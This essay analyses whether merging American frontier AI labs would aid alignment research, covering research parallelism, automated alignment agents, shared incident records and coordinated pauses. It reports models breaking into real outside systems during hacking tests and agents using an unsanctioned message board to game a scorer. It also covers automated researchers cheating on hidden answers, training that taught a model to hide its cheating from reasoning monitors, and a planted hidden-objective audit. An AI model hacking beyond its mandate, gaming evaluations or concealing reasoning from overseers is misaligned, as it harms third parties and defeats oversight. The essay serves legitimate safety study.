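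In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would require many years of slowing down. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

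The disagreement is partly about whether lessons from today's models will hold for much more capable ones. If they do, merging the American projects might give developers enough time to learn them. If Lifland is right, a merger would not give them enough time, because the delay he thinks necessary is far longer than the American lead over China.

More time also does little for an invalid test unless testers use it to make a better one. In peralice's experiment, a model took forbidden shortcuts in 34 percent of ordinary tasks but only 7 percent of tasks it recognised as tests. Running the same test for another three months would only make the 7 percent estimate more precise. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real work is one way to find out whether a test is misleading, but it requires a model that is already in use.

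Rare flaws can also take a long time to find before wide release. Suppose a flaw shows up once in 10 million tasks. A company whose staff give the model 100,000 tasks a day would see it about once every 100 days, while customers who give it 100 million tasks a day would see it about ten times on the first day. Delaying release helps find such flaws only if people use the model in the meantime.

Unusual situations expose some flaws better than a large number of tasks does. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A longer test with the correct settings would not have produced this situation. Testers can use extra time to invent strange situations, and expanding a model's use in stages adds some they did not think of. A merged project that kept its models internal for longer would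 have more time to study each one, but fewer users to encounter the situations its testers had missed.

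## Does alignment need more time, more people or more varied ideas?

A merged project could give alignment researchers more time and put them all on one staff, but it might leave them with fewer approaches to try. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what limits the research. Time matters most if the work is a long series of steps that must be done in order, while extra people help if it divides into separate tasks. Trying several approaches helps if nobody knows which one will work.

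### Work that more people cannot speed up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, distinguishes research that many people can do in parallel from research that needs serial time. Serial time is the time a piece of work needs no matter how many people work on it.

In his example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into pieces that take one person five years, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years. Four people can work on these at the same time, but the job still takes 25 years, whether the field has 184 researchers or 18,000. If AGI were 26 years away, anything that brought it forward by two years would be disastrous, even if it also completed the 900 person-years of shorter work, because 24 years would be too few to finish the four long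 pieces.

Soares thinks that many people can mostly share the work of observing how models behave at the same time, while theory depends more on steps done in order. He doubts that something like general relativity could be produced without one researcher thinking for years, and he thinks some fields advance only when a new generation replaces the flawed concepts it grew up with. Critics replied that his examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide among people, as rapid wartime progress suggests. His side answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve.

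A formula from the computer designer Gene Amdahl shows how much a serial part limits a large team. If a fraction *p* of a job divides evenly among *n* workers and the rest does not divide at all, then

speedup = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

If 30 percent of alignment research is serial and one researcher would need 100 years to finish it all, 100 researchers would need 30.7 years and 300 would need 30.2. Tripling the staff from 100 to 300 would raise the speed by only about 1.5 percent, and no team could finish in less than 30 years. But if only 1 percent of the work is serial, the same increase in staff would raise the speed by about 50 percent. The value of pooling staff therefore depends heavily on how much of the work is serial, which nobody knows.

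Amdahl's formula overstates the benefit of large teams because it leaves out the time people spend coordinating. According to Brooks's law, which the software engineer Fred Brooks stated in 1975, adding people to a late software project makes it later, because experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A group of 100 contains 4,950 pairs of people, while a group of 300 contains 44,850. Managers divide the staff into teams so that most of these pairs don't have to communicate, but the teams still have to fit their work together.

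A merger shortly before AGI would resemble the late software project Brooks described. Staff from different companies would have to learn one another's code, tools and models just when they had the least time to spare. The slowdown would be temporary, so supporters of a merger have a reason to want it early.

Merging could also eliminate duplicated work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that a second team that produces the same paper as the first adds almost nothing. Rival companies that keep their methods secret probably do repeat each other's experiments, and a single director could stop this. Trammell argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the means of dividing it up and recombining it. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity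 in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. By this reasoning, a merged project that already had plenty of staff would gain more from better tools for dividing up the work than from more staff.

### Searching among ideas

Neither time nor staff will help much if everyone is pursuing an approach that cannot work. Suppose there are three independent approaches to alignment, each with a 20 percent chance of success. If the field tries all three, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 percent. If three teams all pursue the same approach, the chance stays near 20 percent. Extra staff may carry out that approach better, but they would have to raise its chance of success to 48.8 percent to match trying all three.

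Approaches to alignment are rarely independent. Suppose three approaches rely on the same assumption, which has an even chance of being true, and each has a 40 percent chance of working if it is. Each approach then has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 39 percent, compared with 49 percent if they were independent. Developers also have to recognise the one that works. If all three look successful but two have hidden flaws, a developer who cannot tell them apart may well choose a flawed one, so variety is more useful when tests can reveal such flaws.

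A single plan that depends on many conditions is fragile for a similar reason. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions on which Google's April 2025 safety plan depends, and the plan fails if any of them does. If each condition had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all eight held would be 43 percent. A second plan with the same odds and no conditions in common would raise the chance that at least one plan works to 68 percent.

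Hiring more people does not guarantee more approaches. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who was training about a dozen newcomers in 2022, wrote that most of them start with the same few bad ideas. He guessed that about three quarters of those who come from machine learning first suggest some way of training an AI to help align AI. He thought newcomers typically needed about five years to reach something plausibly useful, but that they got there faster if they looked for holes in their own plans and argued with people who had very different views, and more slowly in organisations committed to one agenda.

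Wentworth called these impressions tentative and based on very limited data. Another researcher objected that the common proposals were more whole research topics than bad ideas. That objection looks stronger now that AI systems do useful alignment research, but it does not affect Wentworth's point that a larger field can still be relying on the same approach.

Soares finds that experienced researchers do not "stack": a team four times as large does not finish in about a quarter of the time. Each new leader tends to follow an intuition in a new direction, and good colleagues might make that person twice as fast at most. If every direction needed 30 years, adding leaders would make eventual success more likely but not much sooner.

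So a director who put all the leading researchers on one agenda might waste what makes them valuable. A merger would do more good if they had to criticise one another's work. If Wentworth is right about how people improve, junior staff could develop faster in a merged laboratory that kept several schools of thought than in companies where most colleagues already agree.

### How much time would be enough?

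Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, has estimated how the risk varies with political will and the time it secures. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes these situations:

| Plan | What makes it possible | Time or effort for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | 10 years |
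| B | Action by the US government | 1–3 years |
| C | A leading company willing to spend its lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company with little interest | Limited computing power |
| E | Almost no dedicated effort | Almost none |

He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These figures are one researcher's judgement. Time does not explain the whole difference between them, because under Plan A governments also cooperate and developers take the danger seriously.

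A merger of American companies would be most useful if it turned Plan C into Plan B. The leading company could stop worrying that a domestic rival would overtake it within months. But the merged project would have three years only if its foreign competitors were three years behind.

Even that may be too little if Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project are right that alignment needs many years. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough plan for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead. The summary attributes the plan to Ryan and Thomas, who think that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows their advice.

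In that plan, the company keeps improving its AI until the system is capable enough to take over safety research. It then pauses and spends most of its lead on making the system trustworthy. It waits until then because better AI assistants can do more useful work in each month of the pause. Soares's argument favours slowing down earlier, because years of human thought lost before that point may be impossible to recover. The two sides disagree about how much of the necessary work AI can do in the final months.

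Consolidation can reduce the total time available for alignment research. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes a scenario in which companies gather as much computing power as they can to develop AI faster, hoping to spend the resulting lead on alignment later. Suppose pooled chips bring AGI forward by a year and lengthen the lead by six months. Researchers would have six months less overall, although they would have capable AI assistants for more of that time. A merger intended to help serial research would have to slow capability work from the start.

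Small delays may not add up to much. Lifland estimates that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this slightly understates the effect. Banning the use of each new model for AI research during its first 60 to 90 days would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, if the ban began in January 2027 and covered every improvement.

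More time does not require fewer developers. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries. Its proposal would slow research and require laboratories to be more transparent. If governments could enforce this, separate developers would get far more time than an American merger could provide, and they could keep their different approaches.

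### What would pooled talent add?

In one of the two endings of the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional company called OpenBrain suspects that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. A joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, "quintupling total expertise, and decreasing groupthink".

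The enlarged team isolates copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and asks each of them the same questions about its earlier research. The copies cannot coordinate, so their lies contradict each other, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. The researchers can now explore dozens of research agendas in parallel and argue about which are best. They put the most resources into making the AI reason in readable English. The resulting model is still misaligned, but people can generally follow its reasoning.

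Fivefold growth from such a small base could help a good deal. If 30 percent of the work has to be done in sequence, then by Amdahl's formula a team of 50 works 18 percent faster than a team of 10, while a team of 300 works only 1.5 percent faster than a team of 100. Pooling should therefore help most in specialties where each company has only a handful of people.

The story supports consolidation less than it first appears to. The outsiders arrive while rival American projects still exist, and the president shuts down the five trailing projects only later. OpenBrain can reduce its groupthink because some experts have not spent years inside it. A project that had absorbed the whole field early on would have had fewer such people to call on. AI 2027 is also a scenario rather than a test, and it does not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

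In 2023, Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. The combined laboratory is still among the leaders, so merging large research groups need not cripple them. We can learn little about alignment from this case, because nobody can know what the two would have found separately. They also already had the same owner, which made merging them easier than merging competitors.

Some staff would not join a national project, and who leaves can matter far more than how many. Foreign researchers might fail to get security clearance, and others might refuse to work for the government or for a former rival. If a fifth of a 300-person staff left, work would slow by only about 0.2 percent under Amdahl's formula with the same serial share. But if those who left included everyone working on one of the three independent approaches, the chance of finding a solution would fall from 48.8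 to 36 percent.

Today, people who think their employer is making a mistake can also start a competitor, as Amodei and others did when they left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Under a monopoly, people who left could not show that their approach worked on a model as capable as the project's.

Finally, a merger replaces several management teams with one. The quality of research depends on many decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to fund and when to give up on a direction. If each team's quality were a random score between 0 and 100, a single project would score 50 on average, while the best of five would average 83 and the worst 17. Merging five laboratories would therefore probably remove both a very good one and a very bad one. This is a loss if a good laboratory's discoveries spread to the others, and a gain if the worst laboratory can cause a catastrophe alone. A government could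 improve on a random choice by putting the best-run company in charge, provided it could tell which one that was and left its methods alone.

### When AI systems do the research

In September 2026 Anthropic said that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*). If a company can run thousands of AI researchers, combining the human staff of three companies adds proportionally less to the research workforce.

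An early experiment at Anthropic tested ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, which resembles the problem of people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on the correct answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

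The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. But Wen and colleagues found no clear improvement when they tried another of the leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. Some agents also cheated, for example by working out hidden answers from changes in their scores.

Wen and colleagues also compared agents that chose their own research directions with agents that were each assigned a different one. The agents that chose for themselves quickly settled on a few kinds of idea. Those with assigned directions kept more variety, improved faster and ended with a better score. This suggests that a single project could preserve variety, at least among its AI workers, by assigning them different directions.

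In a later experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents work on ten known faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). The agents mostly used similar methods. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods retrained the model on its own better answers, and on power seeking, 95 percent belonged to a single family of techniques. Yet the agents kept improving, and the breadth of their ideas did not predict their results. Giving each of the five a different idea from a human researcher did not help either.

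The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven of the faults they worked on. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

Variety probably mattered in one experiment and not in the other because the problems were different. The ten faults had public tests and published remedies, which the agents read about before they started. When a known approach works, careful refinement can achieve a lot. Even so, when Chen and colleagues accepted only unusual methods, the winning method did much better than the standard one in an open-ended audit for power seeking, though it did worse for sycophancy. The hardest alignment problems have no reliable score, so neither experiment shows how agents would perform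 on them.

Using AI agents as researchers does not remove the need to run some experiments one after another. In the study of ten faults, each method took about 30 minutes to train, so one agent could complete at most 96 training runs in its 48 hours. If each trial instead required watching an agent work for a week, 96 successive trials would take almost two years. A thousand agents could run different trials at once, but any trial that depended on an earlier result would still have to wait for it. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

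Copies of one model are also poor substitutes for people who think differently. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr might have developed quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He expects developers eventually to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because they can change a neural network much more easily than a brain. For now, he considers the similarity between copies a severe limitation. He adds that AI researchers, unlike human ones, will presumably not leave to found competitors. That may speed up the work, but it removes one way new approaches have reached the frontier.

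A more serious difficulty is deciding whether the research is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that have no clear measure of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding whether a large collection of test results shows that a model is safe. AI agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Their results may also share errors, so a thousand supporting experiments can be much weaker evidence than they seem. In physics, later experiments often expose such mistakes, but an AI developer may discover one only after deploying a very capable system.

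People who can check the work then become the scarce resource. The roadmap predicts that beyond a certain point, smarter AI would not produce more usable research, because the company would have to hold it back until humans understood it. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* describes a similar division of labour in the *AI 2027* scenario, where AI systems do most of the thinking while people read the reports and argue about them. If human checking makes up a tenth of the original work and AI does everything else instantly, research goes at most ten times as fast.

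Pooled experts could therefore be more useful as reviewers than as producers of ideas. Several groups could check different results at once, and reviewers who disagree about alignment are more likely to question different assumptions in the same result. A merged project could also have models from its former rivals examine one another's research. If it chose one model family and retired the rest, it would have far more AI systems doing research than any company has today, but they would all be versions of the same model.

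## What can pooled data, incident records and model access reveal?

A merged project would hold every company's models, incident logs and records of how each model was trained. Outside investigators see only fragments of this material today, but each company already has full access to its own. The case for merging therefore depends on what investigators could learn by comparing material from several companies.

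### Searching for a planted flaw

Anthropic researchers tested the value of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They deliberately trained a flaw into a model and asked four teams, who knew nothing about the flaw or the training behind it, to find it. The flaw was a tendency to exploit biases in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing these biases, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. It also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

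Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found its hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. The successful teams searched the training data and tried prompts designed to elicit the aim. They also used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into patterns that people can label.

The experiment is weak evidence of how much access matters, because only one team worked without the weights and data, and it may have been less lucky. A text search of the training data could also find documents that spelled out the preferences, and such documents rarely exist for accidental flaws.

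In 2026, Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises, and Anthropic had to look for an accidental flaw. On July 30 the company suggested that the models had attacked because they believed the targets were simulated, which is what they had written in their reasoning. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation, and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued the task recklessly.

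Much of the new evidence came from resampling, in which investigators restart a model from a chosen point in the record, change the evidence it sees and check whether it acts differently. When they gave Claude Mythos 5 clearer signs that it was connected to the real internet, it acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer rules might therefore have restrained Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 needed a different remedy.

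Resampling also showed that one reassuring result was probably luck. An internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. When investigators reran the model from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack.

Outsiders could repeat some of this work, because Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript. But Anthropic never released two of the four models involved, the research model and an early version of Opus 4.6, so outsiders could not rerun those without its help. Outsiders also could not compare the models' statements with their internal activity or search their training data.

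Even with full access to its own models and records, Anthropic found no definitive cause. Some training transcripts contained the same biased reasoning, but it did not become more common as training went on. The access did let the company correct a wrong explanation within about six weeks. The investigation did not require a merger, since all the models and records were Anthropic's own.

### Two companies test each other's models

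A second company's records can help investigators who need something to compare a model with. In early summer 2025, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Both companies looked for tendencies towards bad behaviour and did not try to estimate how likely real harm was. They published their results together in August.

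Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the two companies used simulated scenarios to test models for cooperation with misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation. No model appeared seriously misaligned. The o3 model was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

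Both o3 and o4-mini learned to reason at length before answering, so that kind of training cannot by itself explain why o3 did better. Differences in size, data or later safety training might explain it. Anthropic's testers could only report the gap, while OpenAI's staff could look for its cause in their own records. In a merged project, the people who noticed the gap could also investigate it.

On the other hand, each company brought tests that the other had not designed. This matters because, as Anthropic's researchers put it, "the science of alignment evaluations is new and far from mature". A developer may have trained its model, deliberately or not, to do well on its own tests, and a competitor's tests can reveal this. A merged project would own both sets of tests, but to get the same check it would have to keep one set away from the people training the models. The 2025 exercise tested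 models that were already public, so it could inform later models but could not stop the tested ones from being released with a serious fault.

### One contractor's error at four companies

The 2026 break-ins are a better test of pooled incident records, because similar things happened at four companies within months. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had compromised outside organisations during tests with the same contractor, a start-up called Irregular. Google later confirmed a similar case, which Willison (2026) describes. The main cases were:

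| Developer | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents in Irregular's tests, the earliest in January | Anthropic found three in late July and the fourth in August |
| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May | Google confirmed it in September |
| OpenAI | A swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July | OpenAI disclosed it in late July |
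| OpenAI | Models reached the internet during an Irregular test | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 |
| Meta | A model hacked another company during an Irregular test | Meta announced it on August 5 |

The Hugging Face case differs from the rest in how the model reached the internet. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. Irregular, the contractor, acknowledged in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had unintentionally made internet access available in some of its tests. Correcting that setting would have stopped a model that found the connection open, but not one that exploited a vulnerability to get online.

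After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own test records and found its first three incidents. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected companies on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models, and Meta made its announcement a week after that. So separate companies uncovered a shared fault about two weeks after one of them went public, although nothing required the others to look.

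Earlier sharing could have prevented several of these cases, but only if someone had noticed the first. If Anthropic had discovered the January incident at the time, it could have warned Irregular, which could then have checked its other tests before Gemini's break-ins in May. But Anthropic missed it, and neither Anthropic nor the companies affected noticed the other three incidents before late July. Irregular ran tests for all four developers, so it was already in a position to see the pattern. A merged project that used Irregular and the same monitoring would probably have missed the pattern too.

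Better monitoring would have helped more. On July 28, in a separate case involving OpenAI's models, security monitoring at UK AISI detected unusual data transfers. The institute stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour. Any developer can install such monitoring for itself.

Pooled records become more useful after an incident is detected, when investigators want to know whether it is a one-off or part of a pattern. Suppose four companies' models share a fault that appears on average once in 10,000 tests, and each company runs 5,000 tests. Each company has a 39 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, but only a 9 percent chance of seeing it at least twice and so having two cases to compare. An investigator with all 20,000 results has a 59 percent chance of seeing it at least twice.

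An investigator does not need to own the models to study incidents across several companies. METR documented dozens of incidents at the major AI companies and, according to The Decoder, proposed that companies keep systematic logs and investigate the most serious cases in depth. Airlines and nuclear operators share incident reports without merging. Amodei thinks every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. A merger would make that obligation automatic, because any such incident would happen to the only developer.

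### Training that hides a model's reasoning

Records of training can reveal mistakes that tests of the finished model miss. When developers train a model by reward, a grader, often another AI model, scores each attempt at a task. If the grader sees the model's written reasoning as well as the result, it may give lower scores to attempts where the reasoning mentions cheating. The model may then learn to cheat without writing about it, and anyone who monitors its reasoning would lose a warning sign.

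OpenAI had a policy against grading reasoning, and outside researchers had praised the company for apparently following it. Then a new automated check of past training runs found that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had reported a similar accident, which affected about 8 percent of the reward-training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A different technical error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in far fewer episodes, but noticing it had not led Anthropic to adopt a process that caught the larger error.

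Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) measured the effects of this kind of training in a small existing run that was not part of any production model (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The share of score-raising shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end. Terms that usually accompany such cheating became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest cheating became 26 percent more common in its solutions, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

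Google also had a comparable run in which graders could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the grading caused the change. An outsider with access only to the finished model would not have had the earlier results or the second run.

OpenAI found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the affected models, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood Research, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and thought the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern from the accident. But he still saw a roughly 3 percent chance that the training had taught models to stop mentioning alarming things, such as a wish for power.

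The reviewer could not narrow this down because OpenAI withheld the scale of its training as commercially sensitive. Graders saw the reasoning in 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned a misaligned goal in one in a thousand of those and received a lower score each time, a run of a million attempts would include about 15 penalties, which might teach the model nothing. But a run of a billion attempts would include about 15,000 penalties.

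A merged project would have no domestic competitors to hide the scale of its training from, so its researchers could compare the change that Google measured with the amount of accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic. They could then begin to estimate how much grading it takes to make a model conceal its reasoning. The estimate would be rough, because the companies' models and graders differ, but it would be more useful than three separate accounts that leave out the important figures.

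Researchers at different companies already collaborate on some of this work. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. But methods are easier to share than the records they apply to.

Preventing the accidents did not require a merger either. If reviewers had read 100 random training episodes and checked what the grader could see, they would almost certainly have caught an error that affected 8 percent of episodes, and they would have had a 78 percent chance of catching one that affected 1.5 percent. Their chance of catching an error that affected fewer than one episode in 10,000 would have been below 1 percent, so an automated check like OpenAI's would be much more reliable for errors that rare.

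### Investigating from outside

METR's attempt to assess four companies at once shows how much separate ownership can obstruct an investigation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also sent each company a questionnaire.

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR researcher who ran the exercise writes that the team had to justify every question in advance by showing an obvious connection to the risk of misalignment. The team could ask whether a model was built to think in something other than English, and all four companies said no. It could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail", which might have exposed a problem nobody had thought of. A friend compared this to checking a building's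 security without seeing the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

The companies' contacts passed the answers up to lawyers and communications staff, and METR received official responses. Because companies could redact what they had shared, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all of it for several months. In a related exercise, one employee worked alone for three weeks and could not tell even his manager how it was going. Once the team could discuss the report with more people, those people raised many new considerations.

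METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. The questions METR never asked were probably a more serious loss, because investigators know when something has been redacted but can't know what an open-ended question would have turned up.

Access on a company's premises is better, but its value depends on the terms. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days in total at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident. They established that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board. The agents found a way to cheat on their hacking test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. But OpenAI chose which week counted as the incident, as Greenblatt notes. A week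 of logs also reveals little about how training produced such agents. Anthropic gave METR broader terms for its own incidents: an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period in question, and permission for staff to share confidential information.

A merged project's investigators would not have to negotiate with four legal departments, although secrecy within the project could restore some of these barriers. They could ask vague questions and follow up on the answers the same day. The METR researcher, who would like companies to open nearly all their research to one another, thinks researchers at competing companies have the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to criticise a developer's practices. A merger would give those researchers the access they lack now, but it would also change their incentives, because they would be criticising their own employer.

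### What a shared archive cannot provide

The archive would be far too large for people to read. A person spending one minute on each transcript would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to read the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed for Anthropic. A merged project would have several companies' transcripts and depend even more on AI reviewers, which can make mistakes. Anthropic found that an automated monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

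Much of the most informative material is also private. Anthropic's search concentrated on tests and training, but some faults appear only when millions of customers use a model, and their conversations may contain medical details or business secrets. A merger would not give researchers the customers' permission to read those conversations. Even Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for near-total openness about research, would keep customer data from researchers and the public.

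Records from different companies may not fit together either. In their accounts of graded reasoning, Google gave the share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention, OpenAI tracked a score for how easily people could monitor the model, and Anthropic gave the share of training episodes affected. Nobody can convert one of these measures into another. A merged project could measure everything again in the same way if it kept the old models, graders and training tasks in working order, since logs alone would not be enough.

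A merger could also remove the comparisons that make pooled records valuable. Models from four companies attacked outside systems during one contractor's tests, so a peculiarity of one company's training is unlikely to be the cause. This is weaker evidence than four unrelated cases would be, because the companies use similar methods, but it still helps narrow down the cause. If a merged project trained all its models from one pretrained base and investigators found the same fault in every model, they could not tell whether the fault came from that base or from the way developers generally train agents.

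Redwood Research's reviewer warns that a flaw may also pass from one generation of models to the next, because OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of earlier ones. Separate developers can check a suspicious result against a model that wasn't trained on that output. A merged project could do so only if it trained a second line of models independently, which would use computing power that the merger was meant to save.

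## Could one project pause more easily, and would it?

Investigators who find a dangerous flaw may need a developer to stop training or using a model while they look for the cause. A developer in a race may fall too far behind if it stops for long. A sole developer could stop for long more easily, but the people in charge would still have to want to.

### What a lone pause costs

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and B will not slow down. If A pauses for six weeks, it keeps half its lead. If A pauses for six months, B catches up after three and releases the next, more dangerous model only three months later than A would have. A pause therefore delays the frontier by no more than the pausing company's lead over the nearest rival that does not pause, and a company that is already behind cannot delay it at all.

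Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A company with a three-month lead could take two six-week pauses before a domestic rival caught up. A merged American project with a lead of 6 to 12 months could take four to eight such pauses before China caught up, provided the merger itself did not slow it down.

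In its 2018 charter, OpenAI addressed this problem by promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful, like-minded project that was close to AGI. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a trigger. The two projects would in effect consolidate at the last moment, and the leader could then slow down without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it.

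However, OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and the charter left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI has not stood aside for anyone. When Altman and his staff discussed a merger in October 2026, he preferred an international inspectorate. The clause is also hard to apply when three companies are within months of one another, because none is clearly the one the others should join.

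In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, had committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument supports any measure that would stop every developer at once, whether a merger or a law.

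### The 2026 attempt to slow down together

Competitors could also agree to slow down together, but antitrust law restricts the agreements they can make. In June 2026, Felstead (2026) warned on the legal site Lawfare that these restrictions might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested.

On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slowing capability gains so that safety work could keep up, without halting training altogether. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

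Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. For the talks between companies, he wanted the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

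Elon Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right", according to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026). Altman and Hassabis also expressed support. Late the next day, Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026).

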